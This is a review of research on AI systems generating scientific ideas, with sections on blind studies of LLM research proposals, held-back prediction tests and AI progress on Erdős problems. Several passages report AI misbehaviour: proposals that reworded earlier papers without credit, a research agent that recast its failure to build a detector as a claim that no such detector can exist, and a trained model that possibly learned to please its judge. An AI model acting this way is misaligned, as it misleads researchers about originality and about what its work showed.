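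Both claims can be true, because one is about a single drug and one form of the disease, and the other is about a class of drugs and the disease in general. Robin added a more specific proposal, naming an approved eye drug and a reason to expect it to help, and the experiment supported both. That is more than retrieval, but once Y-27632 had worked, trying an approved drug with the same target was a natural next step for any pharmacologist.

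Robin's handling of data may be the greater advance. It proposed a follow-up experiment to find which genes the treated cells had switched on, and its analysis pointed to a possible new drug target, a protein that pumps fats out of cells. Clinical Laboratory International reports that human analysts reached the same conclusions from the same raw data.

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026), which discusses both systems, notes that it is easy to mistake a hypothesis that a laboratory can act on for a discovery. Ripasudil, for example, made cells in a dish swallow more debris, but it is not known whether that would preserve anyone's sight. A trial would need a long time to find out, because dry macular degeneration usually progresses over years.

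## Research ideas rated blind and then carried out

A language model ranked the hypotheses from Google's co-scientist, and laboratories tested only a few of them. A better test of a model's ideas needs many ideas from both models and people, judges who don't know which is which, and people to carry them out. A group at Stanford has done this in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with text, where most experiments need only a computer.

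### The first blind comparison

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 104 NLP researchers. Of these, 49 wrote one idea each and 79 reviewed ideas, with some doing both. All the ideas concerned new ways of prompting a language model, because researchers can test such ideas within a few months at little cost. Each writer chose one of seven topics, such as social bias or computer code, and an AI agent supplied an idea on the same topic.

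The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024. For each topic, it searched for related papers, wrote 4,000 short ideas, discarded near-duplicates and expanded the rest into full proposals. Claude then compared the proposals in pairs, and the winners went to the reviewers. A language model also edited every proposal, human or AI, into the same style. In a small check, experts did no better than chance at telling the human proposals from the AI ones.

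Reviewers scored the ideas from 1 to 10. AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty, against 4.84 for human ideas. For feasibility, AI ideas averaged 6.34 and human ideas 6.61, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The overall scores were also close. The novelty gap is modest compared with the variation between individual reviews. In a randomly chosen pair of reviews, one of an AI idea and one of a human idea, the AI idea would have the higher novelty score roughly 60% of the time.

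Several reviews covered the same idea, so counting each one as separate evidence could exaggerate the result. Si and colleagues therefore also ran a test that averaged the scores for each idea. In a third test, they compared each reviewer's scores for AI ideas with the same reviewer's scores for human ideas, which removes the effect of harsh or lenient reviewers. The AI ideas scored higher on novelty in all three tests. In the test using averaged scores, a gap that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time.

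The human writers did not submit their best ideas. Most thought of an idea on the spot, spent about five and a half hours on it and, on average, ranked it in the top 43% of their own past ideas. The agent submitted its picks from a large pool. People would probably use a model this way, so the comparison is reasonable, but it doesn't show that Claude could produce a better idea than a good researcher's best of the year.

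The reviewers also agreed little with one another. The researchers split each idea's reviewers into two groups and used one group's scores to pick the best and worst quarters of the ideas. The other group agreed 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. By the same measure, reviewers of finished papers at a 2024 AI conference agreed 72% of the time.

Of the 4,000 ideas the model wrote on a topic, only about 200 were distinct, counting two as duplicates if the cosine similarity of their vectors was above 0.8. The share of new ideas fell with each batch until the number of distinct ideas levelled off. In a later study with the same software, Gupta and Pruthi generated 500 ideas per topic and got 138 distinct ones, so eight times as much output yielded only about 45% more distinct ideas. This limits how much generating more ideas can help in finding good ones.

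### What happened after a hundred hours of work

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had 43 researchers carry out ideas from the first study, 19 from people and 24 from the AI agent. Each researcher received a randomly assigned idea within their preferred topics. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running experiments and writing a short paper, and could change the details of an experiment but not the method. Another 58 researchers then reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas had come from.

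| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Once the ideas were carried out, the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended with lower scores on all four, but that reversal is less certain. When each idea is counted once, a difference as large as the one in overall scores would arise by chance more than one time in six. The AI ideas therefore lost their advantage, but it is unclear whether they were actually worse.

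Reviewers of a proposal have to imagine its results. One wrote that an AI idea would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed significant improvements. Reviewers of the finished projects could see whether the method worked. The method in an AI proposal called "Empathetic Cascading Networks", for example, did not do markedly better than a basic prompt asking for empathy. These reviewers also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs, problems that had been almost entirely overlooked in the proposals.

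A proposal can also include work that nobody will pay for. One AI idea called for native speakers and cultural experts to rate a model's answers, and a reviewer praised it for that. The researcher who carried it out used a language model as the judge instead, and a later reviewer complained about the lack of human evaluation. This happened with six AI ideas and no human ones. When Si and colleagues left those six out, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores.

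The way the agent's ideas were chosen may have contributed too. Choosing from a large pool by reading only the proposals favours ideas that look good in writing, and reviewers reading the same proposals could easily overrate those ideas too.

Uneven effort could also explain the result, because the researchers spent an average of 113 hours on human ideas and 94 on AI ideas. However, reviewers rated the code equally good in both groups and found that both followed the original ideas about equally closely. A more serious limit is that every idea concerned prompting, so the result may not hold for chemistry or even for other parts of AI.

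### Ideas that someone had already published

Some of the AI ideas may have seemed new only because the reviewers didn't know of similar earlier work. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) told 13 experts to assume that 50 AI-written research documents had copied earlier work and to search for the sources. The documents were 36 proposals newly generated with the Stanford group's software, four examples the group had published, and ten papers by The AI Scientist, a system that writes whole papers.

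The experts gave a 5 when every part of a method matched one or two earlier papers, and a 4 when much of it mixed two or three earlier works without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then asked the earlier papers' authors to check these claims. The authors confirmed seven scores of 5 and five scores of 4, which together covered 24% of the documents. The figure is 36% if it includes claims whose source authors could not be reached.

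One of the Stanford group's examples, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", scored 5. It matched a 2023 paper by Lin, Trivedi and Sun, which estimates how certain a model is by comparing several of its answers to the same question. The proposal used the same method but called the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" a "resonance graph". The Stanford reviewers had missed the match. In 80 of their 298 reviews, they linked to existing papers to explain why an idea wasn't new, but none of them had started from the assumption that the idea was copied.

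A score of 5 means the model reworded existing work. A score of 4 is harder to interpret, because a mixture of three papers may be a real synthesis, though an honest author would cite all three. The experts examined no human proposals, so the rate of copying in those is unknown. Telling the experts to expect copying may also have led them to find too much of it, and the source authors lowered four scores by two points or more. The 24% figure includes those corrections.

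Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, matches text, so it misses an idea restated in new words. In the Stanford agent's more suitable check, a language model searched for similar papers and compared the ten closest with the proposal, but this removed only about 1% of proposals. To find out why such checks fail, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 real papers as new proposals. When Claude or GPT-4o was given a proposal together with its source, it recognised the match 89% of the time. When the models had to search for the source, Claude caught 51% and GPT-4o 69%. Turnitin and OpenScholar, a search system covering 45 million papers, caught none of the 36 they were tested on.

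Finding the source is therefore the main difficulty. A search for "resonance graph" is unlikely to turn up a paper that describes the same idea under another name. Newer models still judge originality poorly in at least one respect. In *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026), no model correctly identified any idea in the lowest category of novelty, even when given the related papers. *HindSight* (2026) found that ideas a language model rated as more novel were less likely to match later papers.

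### What newer models change

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the AI ideas in both Stanford studies and at least 40 of Gupta and Pruthi's 50 documents. Developers have released much stronger models since, so the novelty advantage, the fall after execution and the 24% copying rate may be out of date. The difficulty of judging a proposal before it is carried out is less likely to change with newer models, because it comes from the missing results.

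Nobody appears to have repeated the full pair of studies with current models. In *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which comes close in scale, 105 computer scientists made more than 6,000 blind comparisons between ideas from 14 models and several agents. GPT-5.1 came first, and DeepSeek V3.2 ranked above the older GPT-4o. But the study included no human ideas, so the rankings can't show whether models have moved further ahead of people or fallen behind them.

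Copying could also go unnoticed there. Each model received the titles and abstracts of the works cited in an existing paper and had to propose a new method. Some models had probably been trained on that paper and could have reproduced its idea, and the judges had to assess novelty without looking anything up.

In *IdeaTaste*, the closest recent comparison with people, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave agents the literature in four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025. Experts then compared the agents' proposals, blind, with papers from 2026. The proposals did worse than the papers, with the smallest gap in presentation and the largest in expected success. Proposals whose ideas matched no human paper did worst. That counts against the hope that such ideas are opportunities people have overlooked, although experts may undervalue unfamiliar ideas.

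The human side of this comparison was much stronger than in the 2024 study, so the result doesn't necessarily reverse the earlier one. Researchers usually write a paper about an idea that worked, whereas the Stanford writers submitted something they had thought of that week. The six models also included small, cheap ones, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so the study doesn't show what the best models of late 2026 can do.

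The finding about repetition has held up better. Zhong and colleagues measured how much of each proposal's content was absent from similar proposals, giving more weight to rarer kinds of overlap. Human papers scored between 84% and 88%. Proposals from Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, released in July 2026, scored between 13% and 19% when the agents chose their own topics. When the researchers assigned topics and let agents read one another's work, the scores rose to between 52% and 63%. Much of the repetition therefore came from agents choosing the same topics.

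In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce repetition by not letting the language model choose which ideas to combine. They distilled 16,068 papers on language models into 273 recurring ideas and scored all 3.35 million combinations of three. A combination scored well if its ideas plausibly belonged in one paper but no existing group of authors seemed likely to put them together. Claude Opus 4.7 then wrote up the top 300. These were more varied than the combinations that Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro chose themselves, and human raters who didn't know the source scored them as highly on average as the best of the models' own choices. The method is a more selective version of Gwern's random pairs, though all the material came from one field.

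### Agents that did the research themselves

People did the experiments in the Stanford studies, but Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave that job to agents as well in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, before either paper was public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when the data in a table have changed too much for a model's predictions to be reliable. The papers' authors then graded the agents' answers.

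The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and separate credit for processors. They did all the engineering, including repairing faulty rented machines, running hundreds of experiments and producing complete papers. People fixed a bug in the surrounding software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. The authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

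Both agents began well, with hypotheses that resembled the authors' own early ideas. They then tested these hypotheses on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and gave up when the first results were poor. The agent working on tables dropped six approaches in 14 hours. With about 110 hours left before the original deadline, it decided to argue that the detector it had failed to build could not exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called the inference "a huge leap".

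The agents also had access to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the authors later made. The agents' own reviewing program never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

Lack of knowledge doesn't explain this very well. The authors were impressed by the agents' literature reviews, though the finished papers cited far fewer works than the originals. The agents lacked the judgment to tell a bad idea from a bad test of a good one, and they had no new approach when the first ones failed. They did produce some minor results that interested the authors. One was that training a model only on the style of harmful answers did not make it misbehave more broadly.

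Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and had already answered the same questions themselves. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They published the reviews so that others could check their interpretation. A rerun of the table question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software, produced similar failures. That agent found a real dataset, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days. Newer models have since replaced both GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8. The researchers could not test Anthropic's strongest model at the time because the company had limited that model's abilities in advanced AI research.

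## Predicting results published after training

Reviewers in the Stanford studies could not tell how well an idea would work until someone had spent about a hundred hours on it. A *held-back test* avoids this wait by using completed research. Researchers give a model only what people knew before a certain date and check whether it can reach a later result.

Yetisgen-Yildiz and Pratt proposed this kind of test for literature-based discovery in 2009, and Tshitoyan and colleagues used it on thermoelectric materials. The test is simple when researchers control every paper in a program's input. A released language model has already been trained on much of the literature, so researchers must either use results that appeared after its training data ended or train their own model on old text.

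Answers can leak in several ways. Developers may train a model on text newer than its announced cutoff date. Biologists often post a preprint months before a journal publishes the paper, so a finding dated January may have been online since the previous summer. A model with a search tool may look up the result. Whoever writes the question knows the answer and can reveal too much of it in the wording, as happened to some extent when Penadés's group questioned Google's system.

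### Choosing between two abstracts

The best-known early example is BrainBench, which Luo and colleagues published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2024. Each question paired a genuine abstract from a neuroscience journal with an altered version, in which a neuroscientist or GPT-4 had changed the result, for example from an increase in brain activity to a decrease, but not the background or methods. The researchers calculated each model's average prediction penalty per token on both versions and counted the version with the lower penalty as the model's choice.

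The models averaged 81.4% and 171 human experts averaged 63.4%, where guessing would give 50%. The experts who knew most about a given topic scored about 66%. The models did much worse when they received only the sentences containing the results, so they had also been using the background and methods. Luo and colleagues looked for signs that the models had memorized the abstracts and found none.

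These models were from the Llama 2 generation, and current ones would probably score higher. But a high score doesn't require anything like a neuroscientist's reasoning. In a follow-up, some of the same researchers trained small models on neuroscience papers with the text reversed, and these models did about as well as ones trained on normal text.

Choosing between two answers is also much easier than proposing one, because someone else has already thought of both. If an experiment had 1,000 possible results and a model ranked the true one above any given false one 81.4% of the time, about 186 false results would still rank above the true one on average. A laboratory could use such a model to decide which of two experiments to run first, but would still have to come up with the experiments.

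### Working out what a later paper added

*GIANTS* (He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder task, in which the model has to write the answer. The model reads summaries of two "parent" papers and tries to state the insight that a later paper drew from them. The researchers collected 17,839 later papers in fields from economics to physics. For each one, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash picked two earlier papers whose ideas the later paper combined, then explained the combination. Gemini 3 Pro rewrote this explanation as a standalone statement, which became the correct answer.

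Gemini 3 Pro also scored the models' answers from 1 to 10. A score of 3 or 4 means the right topic but the wrong insight, 5 or 6 means a partial match that misses something central, and 7 or 8 means a strong match.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, by reinforcement learning. The model wrote eight answers for each pair of parents, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored them. Training made answers that scored above the average of the eight more likely and those that scored below it less likely. All 10,335 training examples came from research on language and computing published before July 2023. The test used papers from every field published after that date.

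| Field | Qwen3-4B, untrained | Gemini 3 Pro | GIANTS-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language (the training field) | 4.50 | 4.14 | 5.50 |
| Economics | 4.66 | 4.50 | 5.47 |
| Mathematics | 4.64 | 4.58 | 5.66 |
| Physics | 4.82 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| Quantitative biology | 5.17 | 4.41 | 6.65 |
| All fields | 4.75 | 4.43 | 5.97 |

The trained model, GIANTS-4B, improved in every field and gained more in physics and biology than in the field it was trained on. Training the model to copy the correct insights was much less effective, raising the overall score only to about 5.0. One explanation for GIANTS-4B's gains is that reinforcement learning taught it a general way of combining two papers. Another is that it learned what kind of statement Gemini writes and rewards, since Gemini models wrote the correct answers in every field.

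The second explanation would help account for the strangest result, that Gemini 3 Pro did worse than an untrained model that is far weaker at most tasks. Gemini may also have lost points for good ideas that differed from the later paper's, because the scoring rules do not count a "reasonable extension" as a match. Two doctoral students also compared 30 pairs of answers and, in about 90% of the pairs where they had a preference, found GIANTS-4B's answer closer to the correct insight than the untrained model's. That makes it less likely that the gain is a quirk of the judge, but the students used the same rules and the same Gemini-written answers.

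Qwen3 may have been trained on many of the test papers before He-Yueya and colleagues began training it, since Alibaba released it in 2025. The modest scores suggest the model wasn't simply reproducing those papers, though reinforcement learning could have made it better at using what it had memorized. The choice of parent papers may also have leaked information about the later paper, because Gemini had access to that paper when it picked them. The model was given pairs that had already been found, as with Hinton's compost heap and atom bomb.

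Even GIANTS-4B's answers were only partial matches on average. Gemini's instructions also allowed the insight to be a technique or design choice rather than the paper's main idea, so a match doesn't necessarily mean the model anticipated the discovery.

### New findings in biology

Any fixed set of questions eventually ends up in some model's training data. *Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces DBench-Bio, a test with new questions every month. The language model DeepSeek-V3.2 turns the abstracts of new papers from leading biology journals into questions and answers, discards unclear or trivial ones, and grades the tested models' answers from 1 to 5. The first two rounds covered papers from December 2025 and January 2026 and contained about 8,000 questions in 12 subfields.

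All the models scored low, and mathematical and computational biology was the hardest subfield. GPT-5.2 scored higher when it reasoned before answering, but DeepSeek-V3.2 barely improved. Access to earlier papers through a single search tool made little difference. Agents that alternated between searching and reasoning scored higher than the same model without tools, and using a stronger model raised their scores further.

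Yang and colleagues contrast these results with those on MMLU-Pro, an older test on which the reasoning models got more than 90% of the biology questions right. They conclude that performance falls sharply on knowledge newer than the training data. Scores did drop, but the cause is unclear because MMLU-Pro is multiple choice and mostly covers textbook material, while DBench-Bio requires answers of several sentences about a specialised experiment. A better comparison would test the models on questions produced from older abstracts by the same process.

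The sample questions also differ in what they test. One is about how brusatol, a plant compound, slows stomach cancer. According to the paper, it makes cells break down the enzyme P4HA2, which reduces their lactate and, through several further steps, switches off a gene they need to divide. The model's answer was that brusatol suppresses NRF2, a protein that protects cells from damage and a well-known target of the compound. That was a sensible guess from the literature, and probably no one could have reached the correct answer without the experiment.

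Another question is about how cancer cells escape the immune system. Its answer includes poor display of tumour proteins and a surface molecule called PD-L1, both of which biologists have known about for years. So the test includes some questions that reading can't answer and some that require no discovery, and neither kind shows whether a model can draw a new conclusion from published facts.

Leakage is probably a smaller problem here. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, during the first test month, but developers usually stop collecting training data well before release. Results are more likely to have leaked through earlier preprints, which would raise the scores.

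### Facts that appear only once

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's ability to find new results depends on the *monofact rate* of its training data, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once.

For materials, they counted chemical systems, meaning the set of elements a material contains. Water and hydrogen peroxide, for example, both belong to the hydrogen–oxygen system. Suppose a training set has one iron–oxygen material and three silicon–oxygen materials. Only iron–oxygen appears once, so one of the four materials counts and the monofact rate is 25%. If the set instead had two materials from each system, the rate would be zero, although the number of systems would be the same.

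A high monofact rate suggests that much remains outside the training data. The reasoning comes from an estimate that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, building on work by Alan Turing. If a collector has caught 100 butterflies and 30 of them belong to species caught only once, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 30%. In 2024 Kalai and Vempala used this estimate to argue that a model with well-calibrated probabilities must sometimes make false statements, because it gives some probability to statements it has never seen, and most of those are false. Uzunoglu and colleagues add that discoveries must come from the same unseen statements.

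They derive a lower and an upper limit for D, the expected share of a model's output that is both new and true. Leaving out terms for calibration and sampling error, the limits are

α(1 − ρ)r ≤ D ≤ βr

where r is the monofact rate and ρ is the share of the model's new statements that aren't even plausible. A plausible new statement has a probability of being true between α and β. If r is 40%, ρ is 25%, α is 20% and β is 50%, discoveries should make up between 6% and 20% of the output. False statements come with them. If one plausible candidate in ten is true, a model produces nine false ones for every discovery.

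To test this, the researchers fine-tuned two open models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's Gemma 3 12B, on training sets of equal size with monofact rates from 0 to 100%. Each question gave the elements, some desired properties and the atoms' positions but not their identities. The model had to name the exact formula of a material that entered the Materials Project database after November 2024, which was after both models' training cutoffs. With 16 tries per question, gpt-oss-20b found 21.3% of the materials at a monofact rate of zero, 22.5% at 50% and 27.8% at 100%.

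Discoveries also increased with the monofact rate in a second task, where the models had to find the change to a DNA sequence that would alter its activity in three kinds of cell. Several further experiments tested other explanations:

- **Clues in the question.** Removing the atoms' positions lowered the scores, but the gain from monofacts was almost the same, at 6.7 percentage points instead of 6.5.
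- **Reasoning.** More reasoning raised the scores, but the effect of the monofact rate persisted at low, medium and high effort.
- **Variety.** Discoveries still increased when every training set had 10,000 examples from the same 5,000 chemical systems.
- **Repetition.** When the model went over the same data three or five times, its probabilities became less reliable at high monofact rates and the advantage disappeared.

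The control for variety doesn't fully isolate the monofact rate. It keeps the number of systems fixed, so when more of them appear once, the others must appear more often. At a monofact rate of zero, every system had two examples. At 40%, the highest rate tested, 4,000 systems had one example and the other 1,000 had six each. Seeing several materials from one system might also help the model. That can't explain the main experiment, where the model did best when every system appeared only once, but variety also increased in that experiment. The monofact rate is the simplest explanation for both results, though not the only possible one.

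The effect is also modest. The formula alone allows no discoveries when the monofact rate is zero, but gpt-oss-20b still found 21.3% of the materials. Most of its success must have come from other sources, such as its original training and the clues in the question. One training example listed five elements and 36 unlabelled atoms, and the answer was MnFe₃Sb₂(PO₄)₆, which has 36 atoms. Working out that answer requires chemical reasoning, but someone had already chosen the elements and the structure.

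The study includes one cross-field test. Models trained only on DNA did badly on materials, however many monofacts their data contained. When the researchers added DNA examples to the materials data, a higher monofact rate among the DNA examples generally helped, but not consistently. At the highest rate, models trained on both did slightly better than models trained on materials alone, but they also had twice as many training examples. This is weak evidence that unusual facts in one field improve discovery in another.

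### Models trained on old books

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test. A developer would train a model only on material from about 1911 or earlier and see whether it could discover general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that someone in a closed box cannot tell gravity from acceleration. Astronomers knew that Mercury's elliptical orbit slowly turns, by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). General relativity predicts this extra turn to be 6πGM/(c²a(1 − e²)) radians per orbit, where G is Newton's constant, M is the Sun's mass, c is the speed of light, a is half the length of the ellipse and e measures how elongated it is. Graders could check whether a model's theory also gives about 43 arcseconds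 a century. They would also have to check the theory itself, because the model trained on simulated orbits predicted them almost perfectly without finding Newton's law.

Several groups have trained models on old text, mostly for purposes other than prediction. A group centred in Zurich developed Ranke-4B, which has versions with different cutoff years, starting at 1913, to explore how people thought and wrote at the time. Broadstreet's *History LLMs* describes a Zurich workshop on such models, which focused mainly on measuring the past, deciding what counts as a history model and building one. No one appears to have published an attempt to find general relativity with Ranke-4B.

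*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes the largest of these projects, talkie, a model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. Researchers can't use it for Hassabis's test because its training data includes 15 years of writing about general relativity, but they could test it on later discoveries such as nuclear fission. In the closest test so far, talkie wrote some very simple programs in Python, a language from 1991, after seeing a few examples in its prompt. This shows that it can pick up an unfamiliar idea from examples, which is much easier than inventing one.

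talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* also offers a modern model with the same design and the same amount of training computation, so researchers can check whether a difference comes from the data. According to Levine and colleagues, the old model's prediction penalty rises for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levels off. This is what one would expect if most modern text had been kept out.

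Levine and colleagues found that talkie knows a few details of the Second World War and the United Nations, so some later text got into its training data anyway. This can happen when an old book has a modern introduction or a library has recorded the wrong date. The chat version may also have picked up later knowledge from the language model that its developers used as a judge when training it to follow instructions. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Introducing talkie*, hoped that the developers would publish the training data, which would let others search it for leaks.

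In Machina Mirabilis, the attempt closest to Hassabis's idea, Michael Hla trained a model on text from before 1900. He reported that when he gave it the results of landmark experiments, it sometimes wrote that light comes in definite amounts of energy, or that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. These statements resemble two of Einstein's central ideas, but they are isolated sentences without the theory or calculations that made those ideas useful. Hla knew which experiments had turned out to matter, and he thought the model was too small to do much real reasoning. A related model, *GPT-1905*, had access to Planck's early work and Lorentz's electron theory but not special relativity.

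None of these projects has rediscovered a major theory, but that is weak evidence about what a stronger model could do. GPT-1905 learned from about 40 billion tokens, mainly books and American newspapers, whereas Meta used 375 times as many for Llama 3. Einstein published in German, and an important paper on the mathematics he needed was in French, so a model trained on English text would lack much of what he had read. Developers could add scientific journals and other languages, but there is far less text from before 1911 than they use for a modern model. Training on modern problems might improve a model's reasoning, but could also teach it modern physics.

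If a model did pass, the researchers would need to report how many attempts it took and exactly what they asked, because the wording could give away most of the answer, as "Find a theory in which gravity is the curvature of spacetime" would. A model asked only "What is wrong with physics?" would have to find the problem itself.

### Ideas that no later paper took up

As with Yetisgen-Yildiz and Pratt's test, a model gets no credit for a good idea that nobody has published since. In *Continuous Knowledge Metabolism*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a program on 50 machine learning topics. The program reads new papers on a topic every two months, updates its notes and proposes about three hypotheses. A language model then compared the hypotheses with later papers and classed 5.8% as matches, compared with 3.0% when a model received all the papers in a single prompt. The matching papers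 appeared about 13 months later on average.

A second version of the program also labelled what had changed in the literature, such as several papers agreeing or two conflicting. Another language model rated its hypotheses as more original, at 5.64 out of 10 against 4.20, but only 1.4% of them matched later papers. Its hypotheses matched 3.8% of the time when prompted by agreement between papers and 0.8% when prompted by a contradiction. The next paper is easier to predict when researchers are already working in the same direction, but they may also need the program least then.

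The second version's ideas may have been worse, or too unusual for anyone to have tried them yet. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't distinguish between these explanations and that it penalizes directions researchers haven't explored. Human ratings of novelty don't resolve this either, because reviewers often overrate ideas before anyone has carried them out.

Someone has to do an experiment to test an idea that nobody has published. If a program had suggested fish oil for Raynaud's syndrome in 1985 and Swanson had never written his paper, the 1989 trial might not have happened, and a held-back test would then have counted the suggestion as a miss.

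## Erdős problems: old answers found and new ones proved

Unsolved problems in mathematics are a good test of whether a model can go beyond its training text, because checking a proof takes no experiment. Many such tests have used the problems of Paul Erdős (1913–1996), a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of questions and often offered a cash prize for the answer.

In 2023 Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began collecting Erdős problems on a website. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the total at 1,217, of which 652 were still open in September 2026. Most of the 1,217 are about whole numbers, networks or ways of arranging things. Specialists have worked on some for decades, while others appeared only once, in an old paper that hardly anyone read.

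"Open" has a weak meaning here. It means that Bloom doesn't know of a solution, so there may already be one in print.

### Ten answers already in print

In October 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney typed an Erdős problem into ChatGPT, which pointed him to a paper that solved it. According to Scientific American, he then contacted Mark Sellke, who was on leave from a university to work at OpenAI. They used ChatGPT to find published solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11.

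Sellke accurately announced that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then wrote that it had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" because GPT-5 had only found papers that solved the problems (quoted in eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*). Weil deleted his post.

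Olson (2025) was roughly right to conclude, in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, that the model had simply scraped answers off the internet, but this description understates the result. Bloom had been compiling the list for more than two years and had missed all ten papers. A paper can answer one of Erdős's questions without mentioning him or using his terms, and the answer to problem 1089 was a remark in a paper from 1981. To find such an answer, a program has to recognise that a statement in different words settles the question. In Gupta and Pruthi's study, models often failed at a similar task, finding the sources of copied research ideas. Finding the papers also saves mathematicians from working on solved problems.

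### The first new proofs

Two hobbyists soon made the same mistake. On Christmas morning 2025 Kevin Barreto, now an undergraduate at Cambridge, posted what he believed was the first solution to an Erdős problem produced entirely by a language model. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question himself in 1977, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that another supposed success, on problem 397, turned out to answer a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

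Barreto and his friend Liam Price did better in January 2026 with problem 728, which asks when one product of factorials divides another. GPT-5.2 Pro first solved a version that may not have been the one Erdős intended, then extended its solution after feedback. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes how Aristotle, a program from the start-up Harmonic, turned the result into a proof in *Lean*, software that checks every step of a proof. Nobody found an earlier solution. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, called this a milestone but noted that people had located similar results with similar proofs.

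Barreto and Price had noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it a problem was unsolved, so they worded their prompts to make the problem seem easier than it was. The wording gave the model no mathematical help, but it was still a human contribution.

Tao started a public list of AI contributions to the Erdős problems. Scientific American reported that AI tools had helped move about 100 problems into the "solved" column since October 2025, mostly by finding existing papers. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counted 77 problems on the list for which AI had searched the literature by the end of June 2026, and fewer on which AI had worked alone. People were also making progress before these tools arrived. Bloom's site reclassified 111 problems as solved from the start of 2024 to August 2025, some because someone had rediscovered an old proof.

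The list can't show how often AI succeeds, because people have little reason to report failed attempts. A Google DeepMind team did report how many problems it tried when it ran Gemini on 700 problems marked as open in January 2026. The team reported progress on 13, but for nine of those Gemini had found an old solution. The other four solutions were new. They make up 0.6% of the 700, but that isn't an exact success rate for open problems, because some of the 700 weren't actually open.

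### Nine statements checked in Lean

A second DeepMind team used Lean, rather than human readers, to check proofs. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on all 353 Erdős statements then available in Lean. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a partial proof, Lean reported the errors, and Gemini revised the proof. The agent kept several versions, ranked them and worked on the promising ones, with a limit of 3,000 rounds per statement. It proved or disproved nine of the 353 statements (2.5%).

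Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, give a lower count. The nine statements came from seven problems, because some were parts or variants of the same problem. The agent clearly resolved four of these problems. It also settled a fifth whose wording needed interpretation, two of the three parts of a sixth, and a variant of the seventh.

Problem 125, one of the four, dates from 1996. It involves two sets of whole numbers, those whose digits in base 3 are all 0 or 1 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9 and so on) and those whose digits in base 4 are all 0 or 1 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16 and so on). The question is whether the sums of one number from each set make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to N, however large N is.

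They don't, because gaps appear where a power of 3 lies close to a power of 4. For example, 3⁵ is 243 and 4⁴ is 256. The largest number in the first set below 243 is 121, and the largest in the second set below 256 is 85, so no sum falls between 207 and 242. The agent's proof uses similar close pairs among larger powers to show that, for some values of N, the share is as close to zero as one likes. The proof combines ideas cleverly, but they all come from number theory.

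Lean checks a proof against the formal statement, which may not be what Erdős meant. The formal statement of problem 125 originally used a different definition of "share", and the agent's proof exposed the ambiguity. The researchers corrected the statement, and the agent solved the problem again.

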